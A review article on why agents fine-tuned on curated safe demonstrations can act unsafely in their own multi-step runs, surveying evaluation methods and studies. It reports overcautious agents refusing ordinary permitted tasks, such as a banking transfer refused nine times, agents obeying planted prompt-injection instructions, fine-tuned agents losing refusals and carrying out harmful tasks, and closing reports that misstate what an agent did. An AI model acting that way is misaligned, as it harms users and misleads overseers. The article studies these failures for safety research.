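# Agents trained on safe demonstrations that act unsafely in their own multi-step runs

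## Curated demonstrations, fixed histories and free-running rollouts

In a language-model agent, a large language model carries out a task by using tools. It reads files, sends email, runs commands or clicks through web pages, and after each result it chooses what to do next. Its mistakes can delete or leak data, so developers train agents for safety as well as skill. One common method is to collect records of agents at work, remove or rewrite the unsafe parts, and train the model to imitate the result. An agent trained this way may choose safely whenever a tester gives it a record of safe behavior and asks for the next step, but still act unsafely when it works alone and has to continue from its own earlier steps.

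### The agent loop

An agent receives a task, takes an action, gets back an observation (a tool's reply, an error message, a screenshot) and picks its next action in the light of everything so far. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, a test suite for the safety of tool-using agents, write the loop down formally. Leaving out the reasoning that the model writes before each action, the agent has this history before step $t$:

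$$h_t = (x, o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $o_0$ is what the agent sees at the start, and $o_i$ is the observation that follows action $a_i$. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each possible next action a probability based on the history $h_t$. The agent sees only part of the environment's actual condition, which each action may change. The word "state" covers both this condition and the history the agent sees. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the task, the actions and what the environment returned.

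In an invented office task, a manager asks an agent to tidy a team's shared folder by moving finished reports to the archive, deleting duplicates, and leaving alone whatever people still use. The agent lists the files and gets back forty names with dates. It opens two files with similar names, finds them identical, deletes one, and continues like this for perhaps twenty steps. A colleague has one of the spreadsheets open, but the listing does not show this. That fact is still part of the state, and it may determine whether a deletion does harm.

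### What the training loss covers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that already works and adjusts it to raise the probability of the demonstrated actions. If $D$ is the set of demonstration trajectories, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Each term is close to zero when the model gives the demonstrated action a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so each term is itself a sum over tokens. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this sum for software-engineering agents. The observations appear in $h_t$ as context, but trainers leave them out of the sum because the agent doesn't need to learn to produce the file system's output.

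The history $h_t$ in the formula contains only the demonstrator's actions and the environment's responses to them, with nothing from the model being trained. Suppose that at step 4 of the folder task the model would have put most of its probability on a wrong move. The loss for step 4 is then high and training lowers that probability, but the term for step 5 still starts from a history in which the demonstrator made the right move. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, make the same point about single tokens, where the next input is the demonstrated token however wrong the prediction was. They conclude that the model never learns to recover from failure. That seems too strong, since a model can have gained some ability to recover in earlier training, and SFT need not erase it. The formula supports the narrower claim that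 the loss does not reward recovery unless some demonstration contains one.

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) usefully proposes sorting training methods by where their states come from. SFT takes its states from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that earn a reward, takes them from runs of the current model. Data are on-policy if they come from the current model's own runs and off-policy if they come from another model, a human or an editor.

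Off-policy data does not necessarily harm a model. Nie fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics problems, and a gentle run raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss on two unrelated tests. An aggressive run lowered accuracy to 42.0% and reduced scores on the unrelated tests by about a sixth. The experiment did not test safety, and its results may not apply to agents with access to files.

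### How developers curate demonstrations

The simplest form of curation is to discard bad runs. Developers who want to train for skill run an agent many times and train only on the runs that pass a final test. Slinko and colleagues point out that SWE-smith's developers discarded about 61% of the programming runs they had collected for this large dataset. When Slinko and colleagues read 20 failed runs by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes, so most of the discarded work is sound.

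A safety filter screens for harm instead of failure, and it can be stricter than a filter for failure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. They plant hazards such as phishing pages, deceptive pop-ups and stray passwords in ordinary tasks, and check the environment after every step. Once the agent triggers a hazard, the whole run counts as unsafe, even if the agent later puts everything back. The rule is sensible because later repairs can't undo harm such as a leaked password. But a curator who keeps only the runs that pass also discards the examples of agents reversing their actions after triggering a hazard.

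Other developers repair a run at the point where it went wrong. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026), a training framework for tool use, divides a long task into small units and checks each one. When an attempt at a unit fails, the framework discards it, restores the history and the environment to their state before the attempt, and lets the demonstrating model try again. The finished demonstration joins the successful attempts and shows no trace of the failed ones.

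Editing for safety can work in much the same way as that procedure, which serves skill. The pipeline in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) starts from a harmless run, plants a risk in the tool description, the user's request, a tool call or a tool's reply, and has a language model write the safe decision. An automatic judge then cut 32,787 pairs of trajectories down to 28,705 safe examples. For household robots in simulation, *SafeBranch* (2026) builds its training examples from the safe action at each branching point and the model trajectory around it. In one example, the agent switches off an electric fan before wiping it with a wet paper towel.

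Developers also add demonstrations in which the agent refuses a harmful task. An agent that saw too many of these might refuse everything, so developers usually mix in harmless tasks. *AgentAlign* (2025) derives harmful and benign instructions from the same abstract chains of behavior, and *AgentDoG 1.5* adds 50,000 ordinary tool-use runs to its safety data. Mixing in harmless tasks does not guarantee a balance between safety and usefulness. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, training a 4-billion-parameter model on the filtered mixture raised its refusal rate on AgentHarm, a test built on harmful requests, from 28% to 75%. On AgentDyn, which tests agents under attack through tool outputs, the same training cut attack success from 12% to 1%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 49% to 6%. (Training on the harmless runs alone lowered it to 25%.) Some of the apparent safety must come from the agent completing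 fewer tasks of any kind, so safety scores should be reported alongside task-completion scores.

### What curation removes

In one of the raw runs, the agent moved the entire shared folder into the archive instead of moving the finished reports one at a time. The archive already held last year's files with the same names, so the system kept both sets and added "(1)" to the names of the new files. This produced thirty pairs that looked like duplicates, but in every pair the file marked "(1)" was the one people were still using. The agent then deleted all the files marked "(1)".

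A curator will discard this run, or rewind it to before the bad move and have the agent redo that step. Either choice rightly removes the deletion from the training data, but it also removes the jumbled archive. The twenty remaining examples show good ways to avoid that situation, but none shows the agent recovering from it by stopping, comparing dates, and either moving the files back or asking somebody.

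Hazards planted by a curator do not fill this gap. A phishing page shows the agent a danger that somebody else made, whereas the agent made the mess in the archive itself, and the confident steps it took are still there earlier in the history. Filtering causes only part of the gap, because a skilled demonstrator seldom makes the learner's mistakes in the first place. Yin, Li and Wang (2026) say in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* that expert-written demonstrations rarely cover the agent's own failures.

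*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that work across several desktop applications, compared fine-tuning a model on successful runs with fine-tuning the same model on runs that recover from an error, using equal amounts of text. The agents were then started from bad states that the original model had produced by its own failures. The original model scored 19.9% on recovery, compared with 23.6% after training on successful runs and 35.2% after training on recovery runs. More clean data from the same workflows was therefore a poor substitute for examples of recovery. The test measured recovery from botched work rather than safety, so it cannot show that an agent trained without recovery examples becomes dangerous.

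Some developers deliberately keep mistakes in the training data. The filter in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) retains certain unfinished runs because they demonstrate diagnosis and error correction, and rejects runs in which the agent cheats or keeps ignoring feedback. Slinko and colleagues keep failed runs but give the harmful steps a weight of zero in the loss, so the model sees the mistakes as context and trains only on the steps around them. A model trained this way solved 32.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, compared with 30.9% for training on successful runs alone.

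The method's use for safety is limited because the critic model that marks harmful steps caught only 28% of them in a check against human labels, and the agent is still trained to imitate the steps the critic misses. Datasets called "curated demonstrations" therefore differ considerably, and readers of any given study need to check how the curators handled the steps that follow an error.

### Three ways of scoring safety

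The easiest test to run is a single prompt. A tester asks the model whether it may delete a colleague's current spreadsheet while tidying a folder, or tells it to wipe the team's files, and judges the reply. The model will probably answer correctly, which shows that it recognizes a harm when somebody describes it and there is no ongoing work to distract it.

Fixed-history scoring is closer to the agent's actual use. The tester gives the agent the demonstrator's record up to, say, step 6, in which the demonstrator has listed the files, opened two of them and found them identical. The agent proposes step 7 and a judge labels it safe or unsafe, but the step is never carried out. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses this method, giving the model an instruction and the beginning of a trajectory, asking for its next thought and action, and having a panel of language models vote on the action's safety. A survey,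 *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), calls tests that compare one proposed step with an expert's "offline evaluation" and notes that they remove the feedback between an action and what follows.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) acknowledges that the method assumes the agent would have stayed on the demonstrator's path. It proposes a partial solution that adds the agent's own reasoning to the history as long as its actions exactly match the reference. After a mismatch, the test reverts to the reference, so what the agent sees next still doesn't reflect its wrong move.

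Fixed-history scoring and the SFT loss condition on the same kind of history. Successful training should therefore produce a high score, but that score gives little information about how the agent acts given any other kind of history.

In a free-running rollout, the agent gets the task and a real or simulated working folder, and it must continue from the history its own actions produce. Suppose it moves the whole folder into the archive at step 4, which is reversible and loses nothing. At step 5 it lists the archive and sees thirty apparent pairs of duplicates. The demonstrations taught it to delete duplicates, and that habit now leads it to delete the wrong files. A fixed-history test could have caught the clumsy move at step 4, perhaps as an inefficiency, but it could not have reached the deletion, because the agent would not have continued from its own move.

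An agent's closing message is weak evidence of whether a rollout was safe, because a model may refuse in words and still issue the forbidden tool call, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes. The folder agent could truthfully report that it had removed every file that looked like a duplicate, even if some were not duplicates. Yang and colleagues let each task run to its end in a simulated environment and have judges inspect the tool calls and the resulting state. Some trajectory benchmarks do not score an acting agent. *ATBench* (2026), for example, gives finished trajectories to a judge and measures how well the judge tells safe ones from unsafe ones.

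The three methods can give very different results for much the same ability. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used cases in which an agent has to write a message without revealing private details. One model recognized the private information as sensitive 98% of the time when asked directly, but leaked such information in 33.1% of cases when it had to write the message at the end of a prepared history. The researchers then rebuilt some of the cases with live email and note-taking tools and tested another model, OpenAI's o3. o3 leaked in 17.4% of cases on prepared histories and in 26.3% when it had to fetch the information itself.

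The live runs contained failed and redundant tool calls that the prepared histories lacked. Some of them found the confidential document but missed the public one the agent should have used. When the researchers supplied a simpler function that fetched all the messages at once, the runs became tidier and the agent's messages revealed less. This fits the idea that an agent behaves worse after creating a messy history itself. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap between 17.4% and 26.3% is about a dozen leaks in 150 live test cases.

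Judges also make errors. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper on a privacy safeguard for agents, rechecked 91 fixed-history cases that automatic scoring had counted as privacy failures and found that only 47 were the agent's fault. It describes fixed-history tests as useful sanity checks that do not reflect real use. Errors at this rate could create or hide a modest gap between two methods.

### Four conditions for a clear case

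A study documents the phenomenon clearly if it establishes four things:

1. Developers trained the agent on curated trajectories.
2. The agent scored well on fixed histories.
3. The same agent did worse in free-running rollouts.
4. Its unsafe acts came after its own departures from the demonstrated path.

Few studies set out to check all of these, and the conclusions a partial study supports depend on which checks it omits. Wang and colleagues compared prepared histories with live runs, but they did not train o3 on curated demonstrations. Their result suggests that static tests can understate the risk in live use, but it does not show whether curated training creates, widens or narrows that gap.

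Without a fixed-history score, it is unclear whether an agent that acts unsafely in rollouts ever learned the safe behavior. If it would delete the wrong file even when given the demonstrator's history, for example, its failure is not specific to rollouts. After training on the filtered mixture, the *AgentDoG 1.5* model behaved safely in 53% of cases on AgentSafetyBench, an interactive test, up from 34% before any of this training. That figure alone does not show whether the remaining failures come from unfamiliar states or from safe behavior the model did not learn.

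The comparison must also use the same agent, comparable tasks, the same standard of harm and the same unit of counting. The unit is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent's hazard, meaning the chance of an unsafe act at a given step if none has come before, is a constant 2%. In a fixed-history test, 98% of its steps will be safe. Over twenty steps, the same agent will do something unsafe in about a third of its runs, even though the hazard never rises. Compounding error, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, would push that figure higher, but researchers can only claim to have observed it after accounting for the effect of run length.

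The order of events distinguishes this phenomenon from other failures in rollouts. An agent might, for example, open a shared file at step 2, just as the demonstrator would have, and obey an instruction planted there to delete everything. The agent is unsafe in a live run, and it may have passed every fixed-history test that lacked such a file. But it had not left the demonstrated path before it obeyed, so its own earlier actions did not cause the failure. Distinguishing this run from the one with the jumbled archive requires a record of each step, because a count of unsafe runs would include both.

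Deciding what counts as a departure takes judgment. An agent that sorts the files by date where the demonstrator sorted them by name has written a new history, but the demonstrations still cover its state in the ways that matter. A state is off-path when no demonstrated action tells the agent what to do there. Automatic distance measures may not identify such states reliably. Nie used the words in models' partial answers to measure how far training had shifted the states they visit, and found almost the same shift in two models, although one had kept 83% of its scores on the unrelated tests and the other 95%. Even a well-documented departure before the unsafe act doesn't show that the departure caused it, since a hard or confusing folder could cause both the wrong move and the deletion. To test whether the departure was the cause, a study has to change the history while keeping the task the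 same.

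## Reported cases in language-model agents

None of the cases published so far appears to meet all four conditions, though several meet one or two. In some studies, safety training carried over well to the agent's own runs, but in another, the trained agent became less safe once part of a session's work was done. Almost none of the studies gives a fixed-history score for the same agent that later ran freely.

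### Defenses against prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an agent reads, such as a file or a web page, hoping the agent will obey it. Some developers fine-tune models to resist these attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested such models as agents. They conclude that the training ruins the models as agents without stopping attacks, and that tests on single prompts miss both problems. They cite earlier single-prompt evaluations in which defended models rejected more than 90% of attacks and wrongly refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests, but they did not measure these rates on their own agents.

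They tested three defenses. StruQ fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples in which tags separate the user's instructions from outside text. SecAlign trains on 30,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign, built on a slightly newer model.

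The agents attempted 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. Each run could last up to ten steps. If a model refused or wrote an action that the software could not read, the software returned a failure message with an instruction to try another approach. The researchers also added attack-like phrases to the tools' replies, with a 30% probability at each step. The first action came before any reply, so these phrases cannot have affected it.

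| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Valid first actions fell sharply. The StruQ models mostly wrote actions that the software couldn't read, and the SecAlign models refused, in one case claiming to have no access to files right after the prompt had listed the file tools. Because StruQ's tags might have made the actions unreadable, Li and Zhao removed them before parsing each action and checked the remaining failures by hand. They report that most were real errors.

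But an agent could still complete a task after a bad first action. StruQ on Llama began with a valid action in 22 of the 97 tasks and completed 78, so it must have recovered from an invalid first action in at least 56. This result doesn't fit Li and Zhao's description of early failures setting off retries that the agent cannot escape, though that description may fit some of the other rows.

SecAlign on Mistral completed one task, compared with 49 for the undefended model. Its first action was valid in 52 tasks, so at least 51 runs failed after that point. In one printed example, the user asks the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if the balance exceeds $1,000. The agent checks, sees $1,247.50, and then refuses nine times to continue. These failures are the study's closest match to an agent breaking down in its own run. The refusals already in the history may have made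 the next one more likely. But the agent may equally have been refusing because money was mentioned, which is Li and Zhao's interpretation, and in other tasks it may have been reacting to the planted phrases. The researchers did not edit the history to test whether earlier refusals caused later ones.

Their measure of "cascade failure" is the share of runs that reach the ten-step limit. In every row, it equals 100% minus the share of completed tasks. It therefore counts every failed run as a cascade, whatever the cause, and cannot show which failures were cascades.

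None of this is unsafe behavior, either, since an agent that won't transfer the money is useless but does no harm. The evidence on security comes from a separate test of single prompts, in which undefended Llama refused 82.7% of attacks, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. Some drop was bound to appear because of how the researchers chose the 289 attack prompts. They picked 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they had often got past several defenses. Li and Zhao acknowledge that this set can show what kinds of failure occur but can't be used to estimate overall performance.

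Meta SecAlign did better. In a test of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks, it refused 68.0% of the attacks, compared with 79.6% for its undefended base model. But it is designed for outside text to carry a special label, and with that label it also refused 79.6% of the attacks, while wrongly refusing 3.6% of the harmless prompts. With tool replies labeled in the same way, the agent completed 89.7% of the AgentDojo tasks. It never remarked on the planted phrases, so its resistance to real attacks in multi-step runs remains unknown. Still, a defense that reduces performance this little is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training as such destroys agents' ability to complete tasks.

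The study's main weakness as a case of the phenomenon is its training data. StruQ and SecAlign used single exchanges, each with a prompt, some outside text and one reply. Training on curated trajectories at least gives a model practice at the multi-step work an agent does, and Li and Zhao suggest training on full trajectories as a remedy. Their results are good evidence that safety training on single exchanges can severely impair some small models as agents, but little evidence about agents trained on curated demonstrations.

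### The AgentAlign data, tested again

The *AgentAlign* dataset contains multi-step trajectories. For harmless instructions, its developers had Mistral-Large work through several steps in a simulated environment. For harmful instructions, they collected refusals from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then discarded every case in which a model had refused a harmless task or complied with a harmful one. About 4,000 harmless multi-step examples came from two public datasets. The developers used pilot experiments to set the ratio of harmful to harmless instructions.

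Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the resulting 18,749 examples and compared it with the original. Their test, SODA, contains 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account or an email inbox. The agent may first have to complete up to twenty ordinary tasks with simulated tools, so the history before the harmful request consists of its own actions. A judge model then reads the whole record and decides whether the agent did or intended to do something harmful.

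The researchers measured skill on the 200 multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). A task counts as solved only if the simulated environment ends in the correct state.

| Ordinary tasks completed first | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on SODA, original model | 44.1% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Safety on SODA, after training | 91.4% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
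| Success on BFCL, original model | 64.0% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Success on BFCL, after training | 17.0% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

Training made the model much safer at the start of a session, and on AgentHarm it acted safely in every case. But it also lost much of its ability to use tools. Success on BFCL fell from 64% to 17%, and on API-Bank, another test of tool calls, from 86% to 65%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to refuse or avoid tool calls. As with *AgentDoG 1.5*, part of the safety gain probably comes from the loss of skill.

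*AgentAlign* had reported little loss of usefulness. Sun and colleagues point out that this earlier figure came from the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, whereas BFCL requires a correct sequence of calls. Both results may well be correct for the tests used.

Sun and colleagues comment only on the gain at the start of a session, but their figures for longer sessions are more relevant here. As ordinary tasks accumulated, the original model became safer, which is the paper's main finding, but the trained model became less safe. The trained model's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 8.6% to 17.6% after five tasks and was about 14% after ten and twenty. Its lead over the original model shrank from 47 points to 14, mostly because the original model improved.

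This broadly resembles the phenomenon, since the agent learned from curated examples and did well on a bare request but worse once it had a history of its own. The details fit less well. Safety fell early and then partly recovered, whereas one would expect compounding errors to lower it further. On the other two tests, the drops after five tasks were small, from 100% to 96.6% on AgentHarm and from 64.5% to 60.2% on AgentSafetyBench. Also, a request at the start of a session is not a fixed-history test.

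The dip has at least two plausible causes. In the training data, refusals directly follow a harmful instruction, so a harmful request in the middle of a working session differs from the training examples even if the agent has made no mistakes. Alternatively, the agent's own mistakes may cause the dip, since a model that solves 17% of multi-turn tasks probably has failed or missing calls in its history. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the trained model's history with the original model's, which has fewer such errors. If the dip remained, the trained model's mistakes would not be the cause.

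### Safety training that carried over to live runs

Kang and colleagues got a much better result from curated trajectories. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can read screenshots, on 2,199 successful runs of ordinary desktop tasks, 460 runs in which the demonstrator noticed a planted hazard and finished the task safely, and 81 refusals. The agent then ran live on OS-BLIND, a test that gives harmless instructions in risky surroundings. It avoided harm in 66.3% of cases, up from 5%. Its success rate on OSWorld, which tests ordinary desktop work, rose from 41.8% to 49.7%. A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion raised success to 54.2% but lowered harm avoidance by two points.

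This is evidence that agents don't always lose the safe behavior they learned from demonstrations as soon as they act on their own. It also shows that agents can be safe without being less skilled.

However, nearly all of the gain came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3% of the data and taught the agent to stop. Without them, the agent avoided harm in 13.0% of cases, not far above the 6.7% it reached when trained on ordinary runs alone. With the refusals but without the 460 runs that demonstrated careful work around a hazard, it avoided harm in 67.7%, so those runs added little on this test. They did help the agent keep its ordinary skill. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, success on OSWorld fell to 43.2%.

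Kang and colleagues acknowledge that OS-BLIND cannot distinguish an agent that finishes safely from one that refuses or gets stuck. The agent still did harm in about a third of cases, and the reason is unclear without a fixed-history score on the same hazards.

Plaut (2026) also found a gain in free runs after training agents mostly on other models' trajectories, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The study uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks. One language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools' replies, and a third scores the finished run for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. For example, one user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible but doesn't say to spare important files.

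Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks and paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs from half the tasks and tested them on the other half. One judge scored the training data and another scored the tests, so a model could not do well merely by learning one judge's quirks.

Before safety training, the four models scored between 0.9 and 1.7 for safety. Like the other open models in the study, they usually acted at the first opportunity. When asked to give a patient a larger dose of metformin, one of them guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order. After the training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose.

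Plaut then trained the safer models again, this time for helpfulness alone, and calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Each $S$ is the average safety score after the training named below it. A value of 1 means that the second round did no damage, and 0 means that it undid the first round completely. The average was 0.84, and single models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. Plaut had expected safety to drop dramatically, as it had in earlier work on chat models. Safety may have persisted only because the helpfulness training was ineffective, an explanation that Plaut doubts but cannot rule out.

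One of the four models had contributed no runs to the training data, and its results were similar to the others'. So off-policy trajectories can teach an agent behavior that appears in its own runs on new tasks, at least within one benchmark.

This evidence applies only indirectly to curated demonstrations, because DPO also uses unsafe runs and pushes the model away from them, whereas a filtered SFT dataset contains only safe ones. Safe runs in ToolEmu can also be very short, because a run ends when the agent asks the user a question. Across all the training settings, safety fell as helpfulness rose, and a linear fit explains 77% of the variation. None of the trained models learned the better strategy, present in the training data, of gathering information first and then acting safely. Much of the safety in both studies may therefore come from stopping early, which leaves an agent few steps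 in which to drift into unsafe behavior.

### Refusals lost after harmless demonstrations

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained agents on demonstrations of harmless tasks without adding safety examples. They fine-tuned three open models for web navigation and for writing code, and two commercial models only for writing code.

After training, the agents were more capable but also more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%. The share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 24% to 62%, and the share it refused fell from 32% to 8%. On code, Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 78% of harmful tasks, up from 50%, and its refusals fell from 20% to 3%. Harmful completions rose in all eight comparisons of a model before and after training.

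Greater skill must account for some of this, because a model that can hardly use a website can't do much harm on one. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful web tasks more often (13%, up from 3%) but carried out four times as many as before. However, refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons, which better web navigation or coding does not obviously explain.

The change shows in the first words of a reply. Before fine-tuning, every refusal that Llama gave on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model put most of its probability on words that start carrying out the task. Because the shift is already visible in the opening words, earlier mistakes aren't needed to explain it. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model's replies to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, though its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.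 On harmful code tasks, the method cut completions only from 63% to 48%.

Filtering out harmful steps would change little in such a dataset, because the demonstrations were harmless to begin with. The agent trained on them would still do harm in live runs, because it had lost a habit of refusing, learned in earlier training, which the demonstrations never called for. An observer could easily mistake this for drift away from the safe demonstrations. Kang and colleagues saw no comparable loss when they trained on ordinary runs alone, but their model had started at 5% harm avoidance and had little to lose.

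### Studies that supply one part of the comparison

Safety-trained agents do not always score well on fixed histories. In *AURA-Eval*, models tuned for safety chose an unsafe next action in 24.5% to 47.5% of cases, compared with 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that chooses unsafe actions this often can do a lot of harm without drifting during a run. These models may have trained on material different from the test, so they might still score well on histories like those in their training data.

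In the same benchmark, all 20 models did worse on histories that left no safe way to fulfill the request directly. The frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases with a safe route and in 27% to 40% without one. Curated demonstrations probably lean towards cases with a safe route, since a demonstrator who completes a task safely must have found one. A test built from them would then give little idea of how an agent behaves when its own earlier actions have left it without a safe route.

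*BLINDSPOT* (2026) compares the same tool-using agents over short and long interactions in which a simulated user tries to lead them into unsafe behavior. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 5% after one turn to 22% over the full interaction, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 12% to 41%, and Mistral Large 3's from 18% to 58%. Length alone could produce increases of this size. If each agent's risk of first behaving unsafely stayed at its first-turn level on every later turn, all three would reach these totals within about five turns.

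The simulated user's behavior mattered as well as the length of the run. Every model behaved unsafely more often when the user adapted to the agent's replies than when it ignored them. The agent's earlier behavior affected later steps because the simulated user exploited it, which is a different mechanism from an agent being misled by its own errors. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* points out that harm can also build up from a series of actions, none of which is a failure by itself. Each step can then pass a step-by-step evaluation even though the run as a whole is unsafe and the agent never departed from the demonstrated behavior.

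Drift itself is easier to document, at least for skill. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports it in a student model fine-tuned to imitate an expert model on programming tasks. Each model produced 50 runs on a set of ten problems, and a separate model converted the history at each step into a list of numbers representing its content. By this measure, the distance between the student's histories and the expert's grew as the runs went on.

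Agents that learn from demonstrations move away from the demonstrator's histories, at least in programming. But two runs of the same expert would also diverge somewhat as their choices added up, so the growing distance alone does not explain the agents' failures. The measurement also did not involve safety.

### The cases set against the four conditions

The table includes two cases from the previous section, *AgentDoG 1.5* and the privacy tests by Wang and colleagues. "Not measured" means that the study reports no figure that would show whether the condition is met.

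| Case | Trained on curated trajectories | Scored well on fixed histories | Less safe in free-running rollouts | Unsafe acts followed own departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhao | No, single exchanges | Not measured; cites single-prompt scores | Not measured; rollouts tested competence | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues, AgentAlign data | Yes | Not measured | Partly: 91% safe at the start of a session, 82–86% later | Not measured |
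| Kang and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | No comparison; live harm avoidance rose to 66% | Not measured |
| Plaut | Partly: pairs of better and worse runs | Not measured | No comparison; live safety rose | Not measured |
| Hahm and colleagues | No, harmless runs without safety curation | Not measured | No comparison; live safety fell after training | Unlikely: the shift shows in the opening words |
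| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Yes | Not measured | No comparison; 53% safe in an interactive test | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Partly: leaks in 17% of prepared histories | Yes: leaks in 26% of live cases | Suggestive only |
| *BLINDSPOT* | No | Not measured; one-turn scores instead | Yes, compared with one turn | Not shown; an adaptive user also plays a part |
| *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* | Yes, for skill | Not measured | Not measured | Departures measured, safety not |

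The missing fixed-history scores would be the easiest to supply. Kang and colleagues, for example, already have safe demonstrations and a hazard detector. They could set aside some demonstrations, ask the trained agent for its next action at each step, and compare the resulting score with one from the agent's own runs on the same tasks.

The last condition takes more work to check, because it requires finding where each unsafe run left the demonstrated path. Recording the hazard at each step would help. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of chat models that handle images, aims to track it from turn to turn. For an agent, such a record would show whether unsafe acts occur mostly late in a run or are present from the start, like the lost refusals in the study by Hahm and colleagues.

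## How small errors compound over a run

Even if an agent's hazard never rises, a longer run gives it more chances to do harm. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step $t$, the chance of at least one unsafe act in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

This becomes $1-(1-h)^T$ when the hazard is the same at every step.

Errors compound only if an earlier mistake raises the risk of harm later in the same run. The usual argument has three premises: an occasional mistake, such as moving the whole folder into the archive, takes the agent off the demonstrated path; the agent is more likely to do harm there; and it stays there long enough for the extra risk to matter. If any of these premises is false, errors need not compound.

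### The worst case

The mathematics of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. SFT on demonstrations is a form of behavior cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between a cloned learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length.

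Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Each step costs between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$. Fixed-history scoring can estimate this number if the tester counts every disagreement with the expert, whether or not it is unsafe. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

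$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert always acts the same way in a given state. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. The theorem assumes nothing about the learner after that, so it may pay the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ to the end. Adding this up over all the steps gives

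$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

The last equality holds because the error rates average $\epsilon$ over the $T$ steps, so they sum to $T\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

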